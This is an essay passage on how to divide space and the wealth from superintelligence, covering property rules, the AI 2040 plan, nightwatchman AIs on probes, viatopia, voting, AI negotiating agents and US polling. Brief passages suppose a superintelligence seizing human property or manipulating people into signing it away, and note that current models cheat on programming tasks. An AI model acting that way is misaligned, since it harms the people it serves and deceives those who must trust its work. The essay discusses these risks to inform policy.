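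Locke's proviso limits the billionaire to different degrees depending on how you read it. If she has to leave as good a share for everyone else, she must stop at 2.4 galaxies. If she only has to avoid making anyone worse off than they would be with space unowned, she can take nearly all of it, because nobody on Earth was using those galaxies.

A first-come rule also encourages waste. If ten equally fast companies race for an asteroid worth 100, each has a one in ten chance of getting it and may be willing to spend up to 10. Together they could spend as much as the asteroid is worth. Settlers might similarly use up whole stars to push their probes slightly closer to the speed of light.

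Equal shares avoid a race to claim resources, but someone has to decide who counts as a person, which is difficult if claimants can copy themselves. Someone also has to decide whether an autocrat may hold his citizens' shares for them. And most people would rather own a nearby galaxy than one that takes ten billion years to reach, so a fair division would need a lottery or some way to account for distance.

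Selling space to the highest bidder would be simple, but it would leave out anyone without savings. Very low prices would also make the result unstable. At $250 a galaxy, buyers would get everything for 1 percent of the world's present assets, and a later government would probably call the sale a swindle and reverse it.

If the powerful divide space by bargaining, the result may look like the division of the Americas. Columbus returned from his first voyage in March 1493. Within 15 months, as *Carving Up the Future* recounts, Spain and Portugal had agreed on a line that split the non-Christian world between them. Brazilians still speak Portuguese because of that line. The two countries relied on accounts of one trip to the Caribbean, without maps, and didn't ask the people whose lands they were dividing.

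Under common ownership, humanity would keep the asteroids and rent them out. If an asteroid yields 100 a year and mining it costs 40, including a normal profit, companies should bid close to 60 a year for a ten-year lease, and everyone could share the 60. A mistake about who gets the lease lasts only ten years. The 1982 Law of the Sea Convention already treats the deep seabed similarly. Leases seem the best of the four rules for the solar system, where someone could collect the rent. They don't work for distant galaxies, because the nearest large one is about 2.5 million light-years away and news of a missed payment would take about 2.5 million years to reach Earth.

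### The plan in "AI 2040"

The most detailed public proposal for dividing space is in *AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. The proposal appears in an epilogue and a supplement on space governance. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote small parts of the scenario, explains in *Introducing Plan A* that the team kept it out of the main text because they feared policymakers in Washington would find auctions for galaxies too weird.

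Everyone would get claims to space resources. One reader estimates each person's claim at about a ten-billionth of the reachable universe, or two galaxies. People could trade their claims for assets on Earth, so those who don't care about distant galaxies could sell to those who do. According to the epilogue, today's rich would use their wealth to buy many more galaxies than others have. The poorest would still be rich by 2026 standards, since in the scenario the average person's wealth grows about 200-fold during the 2030s.

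Universal rights would ban slavery and torture everywhere, no matter who owned the place. According to the supplement, it may take a superintelligence to work out exactly what counts as torture. A reader asked why, in that case, the delegates wouldn't have their AIs answer the other big questions of moral philosophy before dividing the universe. A team member replied in the AI Futures Project's online discussion that people should leave most of this to the AIs, and that the epilogue is only a sketch of what their answer might look like. He agreed that making AIs good enough at philosophy could be very difficult.

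The plan sets aside 10 percent of the resources for people who behaved altruistically, which could create enormous inequality by itself. If there were 20 billion galaxies to divide and a million people qualified, each would get 2,000 galaxies, about 900 times an ordinary share. Real altruists might use them to benefit other people, but a prize that size would attract a lot of pretenders. Judging people only on what they did before they heard of the prize would prevent most of the pretending, but then the prize wouldn't encourage anyone to behave better.

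The supplement also suggests a waiting period before anyone may sell, which it calls somewhat paternalistic, and a staged release, with 10 percent of the resources handed out immediately, 10 percent after a century and 10 percent after a millennium. It gives a good reason for setting rules in advance. If people expect bargaining power to decide who gets what, they will spend the most dangerous years of AI development competing for it instead of cooperating to reduce the risks.

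### Does a thousand times more space mean a thousand times more life?

A critic who would be grateful for the future in *AI 2040* replied in an online essay that its permanent inequality is still unacceptable. People soon run out of uses for a bigger house, but they may never run out of uses for more years of life. And once medicine has conquered ageing, the length of a life could depend mainly on energy:

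$$\text{years of life}=\frac{\text{usable energy}}{\text{energy used per year}}$$

Someone with one galaxy would therefore live about a thousandth as long as someone with 1,000, because of who happened to be rich in the decade AGI arrived. The critic adds that people in rich countries still die of poverty because they lack medicine or a home, although their ancestors would have considered them fabulously wealthy.

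How much better it is to own 1,000 galaxies than one depends on how we value extra years of life. A human brain runs on about 20 watts. If someone could store all the energy that a star like the Sun gives off over its lifetime, it would run a mind on that much power for about 2 × 10<sup>35</sup> years. A galaxy of 100 billion such stars would run it for 2 × 10<sup>46</sup> years, and 1,000 galaxies for 2 × 10<sup>49</sup>. If every year counts equally, the person with 1,000 galaxies has a life a thousand times as good as the person with one. On the logarithmic measure used earlier for wealth, that life is about 6 percent better.

 

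But a mind could also grow, think faster or copy itself, which would use up a star much sooner. Resources would then keep their value for longer, as the critic assumes.

Distance weakens the argument more. Nobody living on Earth can draw power from a galaxy billions of light-years away, so its owner would have to move there or send a copy to use it. Nearby stars matter most for staying alive, and the Milky Way has at least 100 billion stars, about 12 per person. Selling two distant galaxies would hardly shorten the life of someone who kept those 12 stars. Someone who sold everything, however, would depend on whoever pays the dividend.

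The critic also worries that if people believe everyone will keep whatever they own when AGI arrives, they have a reason to take reckless bets now and to fight any safety rule that might delay their gains.

### Shares that nobody can sell

The critic's first remedy is to make shares of space inalienable, at least for the resources that determine how long people live. The rule would also ban indirect sales, such as a thousand-year lease. Without it, the critic expects a repeat of Russia's voucher privatization. Most countries already have a similar ban on selling organs.

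The ban would be unnecessary if most people kept their claims anyway. One reader in the AI Futures Project's discussion thinks they would, because there isn't enough money on Earth to buy out more than a small minority. Some might keep theirs for religious reasons, or because they like the idea of new life worshipping them.

The shortage of money gives little protection by itself, because the price could fall until the people who care least agree to sell. If rich buyers offered a tenth of the world's present assets for all the claims, each person would get about $6,100, and a family that can't pay for an operation would probably take it. In *AI 2040*, though, a citizen's dividend reaches $1.6 million per person a year by 2035. If assets had grown 200-fold, an offer of a tenth of them would be worth about $1.2 million per person, less than one year's dividend. Few people would need to sell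 at that price, though those who saw no use for a galaxy still might. A waiting period that lasts until everyone is rich would therefore prevent the most desperate sales.

A complete ban would also block trades that help both sides. *Stratified Utopia* gives an example with two parties, one of which values nearby resources 100 times as much as distant ones, while the other has the opposite preference. If each gets half of both, each scores 50.5 out of a possible 101. If they trade so that each has all of the resources it prefers, each scores 100, nearly double.

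The law could allow people to exchange space for space but not for money or goods on Earth. It could also cap holdings at ten ordinary shares, so that at least a tenth of humanity would always own some of the universe. Both rules are easy to evade, because an owner could keep the title to a galaxy and promise to run it as someone else wishes. The most sensible rule would probably give each person a small share close to home that they could not trade or give away, enough for a very long life, and let them trade the rest.

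As the critic argues, unsold asteroids and nearby stars need not go to waste, because an owner could mine them and send the output home. But this wouldn't work for the most distant galaxies a probe can reach. The universe is expanding, so by the time the probe arrived, it could no longer send anything back.

### Leaving most of space for later

The critic's other remedy is to hand out only the first 1,000 light-years now and assign each further shell of 1,000 light-years later, through some competition or civic process. The first shell holds roughly ten million stars, one for every 800 people. Each person's equal share could still run a 20-watt mind for more than 10<sup>32</sup> years. The plan would leave more than 99.9 percent of the Milky Way, and every other galaxy, for people who may know better how to use them.

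Waiting would lose little of the reachable universe. Cosmic expansion carries about four of its 20 billion galaxies out of range each year, so a delay of 1,000 years would lose about 4,000.

The winners of the first round might also win the later ones. Suppose the first round distributes 10 percent of everything and one alliance ends up with 60 percent of that. If richer contestants have the advantage later, the alliance could take the remaining 90 percent and finish with 96 percent of the universe. Anyone able to copy themselves would also have a reason to do so before each round. The critic suggests treating clones as a single claimant and adjusting the contest for people who have enhanced themselves, but hasn't worked out how.

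A rule fixed today, such as equal shares in every round, would help prevent the first winners from controlling later rounds. But it would also limit people's ability to change their minds, which is much of the reason to wait. *Carving Up the Future* suggests settling now only what nearly everyone wants to rule out, such as immortal sadistic dictators or minds designed to lie about whether they are suffering. A treaty could fix that list early and leave the division of galaxies undecided.

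### Dividing space by what people value

*Stratified Utopia* proposes dividing the universe among values instead of people. Values it calls mundane, such as raising children or partying at the weekend, need little space and concern the near future. Exotic values, such as creating as much happiness as possible, can use any amount of matter anywhere. The essay would therefore give Earth and its surroundings to mundane values and the distant galaxies to exotic ones.

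The result would be a series of layers around Earth. Earth itself would stay much as it is, but without extreme poverty or factory farming. People in the next layer would live for centuries, those further out would change their bodies, and those beyond them would live in simulations. The outermost layers might contain only matter arranged to produce as much welfare as possible, with nothing we would recognise. Each side would get about 99 percent of what it wants.

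The essay argues that markets, bargaining and even war could all lead to this arrangement, because each side would give up what it cares about least. It still puts the chance at only about 5 percent, the product of four estimates: a 75 percent chance that resources go to the side whose values favor them most, 50 percent that the two sides have comparable influence at the time, 45 percent that they still want different things, and 30 percent that the arrangement lasts.

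The lifespan argument casts doubt on the third of these numbers. Wanting to stay alive is a very mundane value, and if more energy lets people live longer, ordinary people may want distant stars. Wanting to be richer than the neighbours could have the same effect, though the essay argues that people show off with expensive things and distant stars would be cheap.

People's values can also conflict over the same place. One commenter imagines a person who sees wild nature as full of suffering and another who would find a world managed by AI a kind of torture. However much distant space each received, they would still disagree about what should happen to the forests on Earth. The essay's author concedes a similar problem with holy sites such as the Temple Mount in Jerusalem, which Jews and Muslims both revere.

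Life in the inner layers might be unfair too. The essay proposes hiding the outer layers from people on Earth to keep ordinary life meaningful. Those people would then live shorter and poorer lives without knowing that anything better existed. The essay also proposes offering them a move outward when they die, if they would want it on reflection. Telling them beforehand seems more respectful, even if it makes ordinary life feel less meaningful.

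### A nightwatchman on every probe

All these divisions need enforcement. If an aggressor conquers a neighbour's galaxy, the rest of the universe may not find out for millions of years. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) develops an idea that the *AI 2040* supplement mentions in passing. Every probe that leaves the solar system would have to carry a superintelligent AI that enforces a short list of rules wherever the probe lands. The name comes from Nozick's nightwatchman state, which only protects people and property. An earlier essay, *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, proposed a similar system as the centrepiece of a treaty between the United States and China.

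The nightwatchman would stay stronger than anyone else in its star system. It would stop colonists from seizing other people's resources, creating suffering on an astronomical scale, or building anything that could destroy the universe, if physics allows that. It would let new probes leave only if they carried a copy of it. It could also enforce contracts. For example, Earl on Earth and Andy in the Andromeda galaxy might each promise to use some resources as the other wishes. Without the nightwatchman, Earl would have to wait about two million years to learn that Andy had cheated.

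Forethought thinks that a disaster that is rare in any one galaxy becomes nearly certain to happen somewhere when there are billions of galaxies. If each of 20 billion galaxies had a one in a billion chance of producing a civilization that could destroy everything around it, we should expect about 20 such civilizations.

Rules for dividing up space could be as permanent as the problems they are meant to prevent. Whoever writes them may lock in their own mistakes for billions of years, a power no government in history has had. Making the rules hard to change may stop moral progress, but making them easy to change may let somebody hijack them. Updates also travel no faster than light, so the result of a vote on Earth would take millions of years to reach other galaxies.

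A bug would be just as serious. Suppose any design has a 1 percent chance of a fatal flaw. If all nightwatchmen share one design, there is a 1 percent chance that they all fail. If they use 100 independent designs, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one design is flawed. Using many designs is better if a flawed nightwatchman only mistreats its own region, but much worse if it lets someone destroy the universe.

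Forethought would limit the damage by keeping the list of rules short, delaying the first probes until people have thought carefully, and perhaps having the nightwatchmen switch themselves off once the galaxies are too far apart to affect one another. Delay loses so few galaxies that the case for waiting is strong. Forethought would probably oppose the scheme if nobody could guarantee that the nightwatchmen would enforce only the short list. Even with that guarantee, colonists would live under a power they couldn't remove, which Pettit would call domination.

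### Would human property survive superintelligence?

*On Owning Galaxies* rejects the premise of all these plans. Property rights are entries in government databases, and they last only as long as someone powerful enforces them. The Spanish had better weapons than the Aztecs and took their gold. A superintelligence that could keep the universe for itself has no obvious reason to give it to humans. Even one that strictly honored contracts could persuade people to sign away everything they own.

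The essay adds that an AI that really cared about humanity wouldn't preserve the distribution of wealth that existed when it arrived. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* raises the possibility that the first superintelligences might rule like benevolent gods and level out our inequalities. *Dos Capital* points out that predictions about people owning galaxies rest on an unstated assumption that others will respect private property forever and at any scale.

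One reply comes from game theory. Suppose two evenly matched animals meet over a territory worth 10 points, and the loser of a fight loses 30. If both fight, each loses 10 on average. If both accept that whoever got there first keeps it, each gains 5 on average. Wolves respect boundaries in roughly this way, and several superintelligences might do the same. But following the rule is worthwhile only when fighting is risky. Against an owner who can't fight back, the attacker gains 10. Humans would be safe only if the AIs feared that robbing us would undermine their agreements with one another, and *On Owning Galaxies* doubts that we would be parties to those agreements.

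Another reply is that superintelligence may obey its developers. Companies already train their models to follow written specifications, which include obeying the law. If that training became reliable, today's governments and courts could keep operating with AI advice, and money and property could remain in place. Critics answer that current models still cheat on programming tasks, and that ordinary shareholders have no say over what a company's executives write into the specification.

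The objection is a stronger argument against buying AI stocks now in the hope of owning a galaxy later than it is against planning how to divide space. If superintelligence turns out hostile, no rule for dividing space will matter, but nobody will have lost much by writing one. If it follows instructions, an equal claim in a treaty could be as enforceable as a share certificate, provided somebody instructs the AI to respect it.

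## Who should decide the division, and when

Somebody would have to write such a treaty, and people disagree about what a just one would contain. They might agree more easily on a fair way of deciding its terms.

Rawls distinguished cases in which a fair procedure guarantees a fair outcome from cases in which it doesn't. If gamblers freely enter a fair bet, any result is fair, because nothing apart from the game determines who should win. In a criminal trial there is a right answer, and even a properly run trial can convict an innocent person.

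Dividing the gains looks more like the trial, because a fair procedure can still give an unfair result. Suppose 100 people vote on how to share 1,000 units, and 51 of them vote to split everything among themselves. They get about 19.6 units each and the other 49 people get nothing, although everyone had an equal vote. A vote also can't settle who takes part in it, so somebody has to decide beforehand whether foreigners, children or digital minds count. A fair procedure can therefore replace agreement on how to divide what remains above the minimum guarantee, but the guarantee and the list of participants have to be settled first.

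### The case for deciding early

People accept equal terms more readily while they might still lose. Veil-of-ignorance experiments create that uncertainty artificially, but the uncertainty is real before superintelligence is developed. MacAskill, writing for Forethought, argues that the United States should want to promise to share power and benefits, because 80 percent of a very large total is much better than an 80 percent chance of all of it.

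As in Drexler's argument, this holds only while the country could plausibly lose. On the logarithmic measure, a country that has 1 unit now should accept a guaranteed 800 rather than gamble on 1,000, unless it is more than about 97 percent sure of winning. So it might sign a deal this year but reject the same deal next year because its lead has grown.

Early choices about procedure also tend to last. MacAskill points out that institutions rarely change how they make decisions, even when better methods exist, because any change shifts the balance of power.

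The uncertainty about who will win is already uneven, though. Nobody knows which American company will be ahead in 2028, so those companies could plausibly agree on equal terms. But Malawians know that their country won't win, and so does everyone who negotiates with their government. Uncertainty therefore gives the contenders much less reason to be generous to Malawians than to each other.

### Viatopia and the long reflection

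The case for waiting is that people have often been wrong about justice, and superintelligence could make their mistakes permanent. If the British Parliament had fixed voting rights forever in 1832, about 97 percent of the population would have been shut out. With AGI, a government might be able to enforce such a law indefinitely.

MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord have promoted the idea of a long reflection, a stable period in which humanity is safe from catastrophe and works out what the best kind of society would be. MacAskill now prefers the broader idea of a viatopia, which he defines for Forethought as an intermediate society on track for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. Just as a teenager can get a good education before choosing a career, a society can keep its options open and seek wealth, knowledge and peace before it agrees on what they are for. The long reflection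 is one version of viatopia, and it might not take many years if superintelligence does much of the thinking.

MacAskill contrasts this with designing a perfect society, which has usually produced something later generations found horrible. He also contrasts it with fixing the most urgent problem, then the next. During the transition, many urgent problems would arrive together, and people would need a way to choose between, say, speeding up AI to cure diseases and slowing it down to become wiser first.

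MacAskill also defines a viatopia formally, as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome, meaning one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. If that outcome is worth 100 and extinction is worth 0, a society with a 60 percent chance of the best feasible outcome and a 40 percent chance of extinction would count as a viatopia, while a safe and pleasant society that was certain to score 45 would not. Many people would choose the second. MacAskill's informal list of conditions, which includes a very low risk of catastrophe, is a better guide than the formula.

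One reader of the essay objected to the word "we", writing that most people are unwilling or unable to have such a discussion and that the rest can't agree on anything significant. Another difficulty is that people may have to decide who controls the armies and the most powerful AI systems before the world is safe enough for reflection, and those are some of the questions they wanted to postpone.

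### Agreements that expire

As a compromise, MacAskill proposes making new laws and institutions explicitly temporary, so that they lapse unless renewed. Thomas Jefferson thought every constitution and law should expire after 19 years, because "the earth belongs always to the living generation". Intelsat, the satellite consortium, started with interim agreements. Its members began negotiating permanent ones after five years, and these took effect four years later. According to MacAskill, the temporary start helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. He thinks this approach especially suits AI rights and space resources, where nobody yet knows the right answer.

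The time limit could depend on computation instead of calendar time, since a society of fast-thinking machines may change a great deal in a year. If computing power doubled every year, a law that expired after 20 years' worth of computation at today's rate would last about four years.

What happens when an agreement expires matters even more. Suppose the countries that host AI companies promise the rest of the world 10 percent of AI profits for 20 years. If the payments then stop, the host countries can keep all the profits by refusing to renew the deal. They would gain nothing by stalling if the old terms continued until both sides agreed on new ones.

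Temporary terms suit people whose bargaining position will improve. The countries that joined Intelsat could hope to have more to offer nine years later, whereas a country without its own AI may have less to offer in 20 years. Such a country should want the guaranteed minimum to be permanent and only the division of gains above that minimum to expire.

### Who is in charge while everyone waits

Postponing a decision leaves the strongest party in charge in the meantime. In MacAskill's own account of how superintelligence might arrive, whoever builds it has to decide whose orders it follows, and the most obvious choice is the project's governing board. If superintelligence then did more than 99 percent of the economy's work, the board could turn into something like a world government and would decide for itself whether to hand power back to others.

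Suppose one party owns 10 percent of the world's machines and doubles its stock every year, while everyone else's stock doubles every two years. After five years it owns 39 percent, and after ten years 78 percent. If humanity spent those ten years reflecting on justice and did nothing about ownership, that party could ignore humanity's conclusions.

Waiting to decide the division is safe only if something stops the leader from widening its lead. The most sensible plan is probably to settle two things early, the minimum guarantee and a limit on how much any one party may control, and to leave the rest for later. The leader will resist that limit more strongly every year, which is a reason to start with it.

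### Votes and bargains

Every way of deciding fails somebody. The table compares four.

| Method | Who loses out when others prevail | Whom money can sway | Whom it may misrepresent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes and citizens' assemblies | minorities, and foreigners without a vote | politicians, or assembly members once their names are known | voters who misunderstood the question |
| Bargaining between states and companies | countries with nothing to withhold | leaders and negotiators | people living under autocrats |
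| AI agents negotiating for individuals | people with little to trade | people who need cash now | people with weak or disloyal agents |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | people with unusual values | whoever programs the system | anyone, since nobody can check the result |

The voting method can decide the result. Suppose 40 of 100 people want owners to keep everything, 35 want a cash dividend, and 25 want a public fund. If each person votes for one option and the option with the most votes wins, the owners keep everything, although 60 people wanted the gains shared. Under approval voting, people tick every option they can accept. If those 60 tick both forms of sharing, each form beats the owners' option by 60 to 40, and a second vote can choose between them. MacAskill considers approval voting far superior and complains that hardly any major institution has learned from decades of research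 on voting.

Another option is a citizens' assembly, whose members are ordinary people picked by lottery to study a question and debate it. A world assembly of 1,000 people would include about 42 Americans and perhaps three Malawians. Any given group of eight million people would have a 37 percent chance of having no member in it. Lobbyists can't bribe the members before the lottery because nobody knows who they will be, but after it, 1,000 people are much easier to bribe, threaten or persuade than eight billion.

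When states and companies bargain, the result depends on what each can withhold. MacAskill notes that Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan supply essential parts of the chip industry. Chip factories are slow to build, so these countries would have substantial bargaining power early on. They would presumably lose it once the leader in AI could make everything itself, so they have their own reason to negotiate the division early.

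At a summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. Summit participants also proposed shared regional pools of chips to give every country a basic level of computing power, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that Guterres suggested starting with safety measures, testing and basic oversight requirements. Such a framework would not divide the gains, but EconoTimes' *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that he also said countries exposed to the technology should have a voice in decisions about it. The same principle could apply to decisions about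 dividing the gains.

One year is ambitious, since Intelsat took nine years to reach its permanent agreements. The United States is also moving in another direction. In September, Donald Trump got several top executives to sign an agreement that relies mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*. Giving countries a voice also doesn't guarantee that their people have one. In the UN General Assembly, Barbados, with about 280,000 people, has the same vote as India, and an ambassador chosen by a dictator votes on behalf of the whole country.

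### AI agents that negotiate for people

Individuals could also bargain for themselves. The economist Ronald Coase argued that if bargaining were cheap and easy, a polluter and its neighbours could make a deal that left both better off, without regulation. In practice, thousands of neighbours can't find one another, agree on a price and enforce it. Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, argues in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* that personal AI agents could do all this almost for free. If a factory wanted to pollute more, the agents of 10,000 residents could instantly form a coalition and name a price.

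Even if the agents bargain perfectly, the result depends on who starts with which rights. Suppose a factory would earn an extra 50 by polluting, and the residents would want 100 to put up with the smoke but have only 10 in total. If the residents start with a right to clean air, the factory's extra earnings won't cover their price, and the air stays clean. If the factory starts with a right to pollute, the residents can't afford to pay it to stop, and the air gets dirty.

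Krier accepts this and says a society must choose the starting rights collectively. He would begin with existing law and let democratic politics change it. Agents can then help people trade their shares of the gains, but an agent has nothing to offer on behalf of someone who starts with no share. Krier suggests that agents give everyone an equal vote on some community decisions, regardless of wealth, and that governments could pay for basic agents for the poor.

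A basic agent may not be enough, because a stronger one can get better prices. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a December 2025 experiment in which Claude models bought and sold the belongings of 69 Anthropic employees, each with a budget of $100. In the version whose deals were honored, the agents made 186 deals without checking with anyone. The researchers also ran versions in which each employee had an even chance of getting a weaker model. For the same item, the stronger model got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was $12. Asking an agent to negotiate aggressively made no significant difference.

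The employees with weaker agents didn't seem to notice. They rated their deals as fair as everyone else rated theirs, and of the 28 who had a weaker agent in one version and a stronger one in another, 11 preferred the weaker agent's results. This was a small experiment among colleagues trading things like snowboards and ping-pong balls. But people who don't know they are losing won't ask for a better agent, and the loss would matter much more if the agent were negotiating their share of the economy.

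An agent may also serve interests besides those of the person it represents. According to *The Coasean Singularity?*, the effects of these agents will depend on whether they work within one company's platform or across several. If an AI company supplied the agents that negotiated with it over how to divide its profits, people would have little reason to trust the result.

Rulers are harder to hold to a bargain, because no court can force them to keep it. Krier hopes public records and automated audits would make cheating riskier for them. That might restrain a government that fears losing the next election, but probably not one with an army of robots that follow its orders.

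### Coherent extrapolated volition

In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed that an AI carry out humanity's coherent extrapolated volition, meaning what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be, and had matured together for longer. The AI would act where these extrapolated wishes agreed and hold back where they conflicted. He meant this as a starting point that would give way to whatever process people would choose next, and he suggested letting someone inspect the outcome and veto it.

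Suppose that, on reflection, 95 of 100 people would want to cure every disease, while 55 would divide space equally and 45 would give more to those who built the machines. An AI that acted only on broad agreement would cure the diseases and leave space undivided. Unless it also stopped whoever was already mining the asteroids, they would carry on, so holding back would favour them, just as waiting would.

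The proposal might correct mistakes that everyone now makes, which an ordinary vote can't do. But if Mariam rejects her share, the AI could answer that a wiser Mariam would have accepted it, and she couldn't prove it wrong, just as she couldn't if a dictator made the same claim. The programmers would also have to choose whose wishes count and how far to extrapolate them. It seems safer to use such predictions as advice. An AI could tell voters which of their opinions they would probably come to regret, and the voters could still ignore it.

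### The freedom to leave

People who lose a vote suffer less if they can move somewhere with different rules. Nozick imagined many communities, each with its own idea of a good life. Anyone could leave their community, and no community could impose its idea on the others. MacAskill has proposed something similar and hopes that the best societies would win out over time as people chose freely among them.

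How well this works depends on what people may take with them. In the earlier economy of 1,000 units, someone who owns nothing has 0.5 units a year and may be unable to afford the journey, especially if they lose their dividend when they leave. If the richest person, who receives 513.5 units, moves away with everything, the community loses more than half of its income. Exit rights could then make redistribution impossible. A better rule would let everyone keep their minimum guarantee wherever they live and tax large fortunes before their owners take them elsewhere.

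Some people can't leave, either because nowhere else will admit them or because they are too young to choose. A digital mind can't leave if its owner controls the only computer it runs on.

A community can stop its members from leaving, so some outside power has to be strong enough to let them out. Nobody can leave that power's territory, which is the same problem as with the nightwatchman on every probe. The power would also have to decide who counts as free to leave, such as whether children are free if their sect teaches them nothing about the outside world. The more such questions it decides, the more it governs everyone. Requiring several independent bodies to agree before it used force would make it less likely to become a tyrant, but slower to rescue anyone.

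### What the public says

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. Five Nobel laureates and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak signed it, according to *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* in Transformer, whose publisher receives money from the institute.

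The statement doesn't define strong buy-in or specify which public has to give it. It concerns whether to build superintelligence, but people can hardly judge that without knowing what they would get out of it. A worker might accept some risk for a secure income but refuse the same risk if all the profits went to shareholders. If public consent matters, this is another reason to settle at least a minimum in advance.

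The Future of Life Institute also surveyed 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64 percent opposed developing superhuman AI for now. According to Transformer, 30 percent said it should never be developed, and 34 percent said it should be developed only once it is safe and controllable. Five percent wanted development "as quickly as possible". Fortune (2025) reported that the institute's president, Max Tegmark, concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", but that figure counts anyone who was unsure as an opponent. The institute campaigns on this issue, so polls by others are a useful check.

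When the institute asked who should determine the path of advanced AI, international scientific organizations came first and national government agencies a very close second. Other pollsters offered different choices:

- Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) surveyed 1,690 adults in June 2026. Asked who should have final authority when the government and AI companies disagree about safety, 49 percent chose the government and 15 percent the companies.
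- Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 1,330 adults in February and March 2026 whether "the federal government" or "state governments" should take the lead on regulating AI. The federal government got 52 percent and the states 15 percent, while 33 percent were not sure.

Neither question offered an international body, so they can't show whether Americans would prefer one.

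Support for sharing the gains depends on how the question is worded. In a Verasight survey, 69 percent favoured requiring AI companies to transfer 50 percent of their stock to a fund owned by the American public. Support was 64 percent in a randomly chosen group that saw the same proposal with Senator Sanders's name attached. Among Republicans, his name lowered support from 59 to 48 percent.

Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026) reports a July poll in which 1,000 adults could select any of seven policies. A dividend for all Americans, funded by taxing AI companies and data centers, was the most popular, but only 39.9 percent selected it. In another 2026 poll, reported in Just Capital's *65% of Americans Believe They Should Financially Benefit From AI Wealth*, 65 percent thought everyone should benefit directly from the wealth AI companies create. Most groups preferred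 cash, while the youngest leaned towards ownership stakes and other structural measures. The article gives neither the sample size nor the exact question, so it deserves less weight.

People readily approve of sharing the gains when a pollster suggests it, but fewer choose it from a list of options, and attaching a politician's name to the proposal can change their minds. That is probably enough support to start a public fund, but not enough to protect it from a determined opponent. These polls surveyed only Americans, who might feel differently about a fund that also paid the other 96 percent of humanity.
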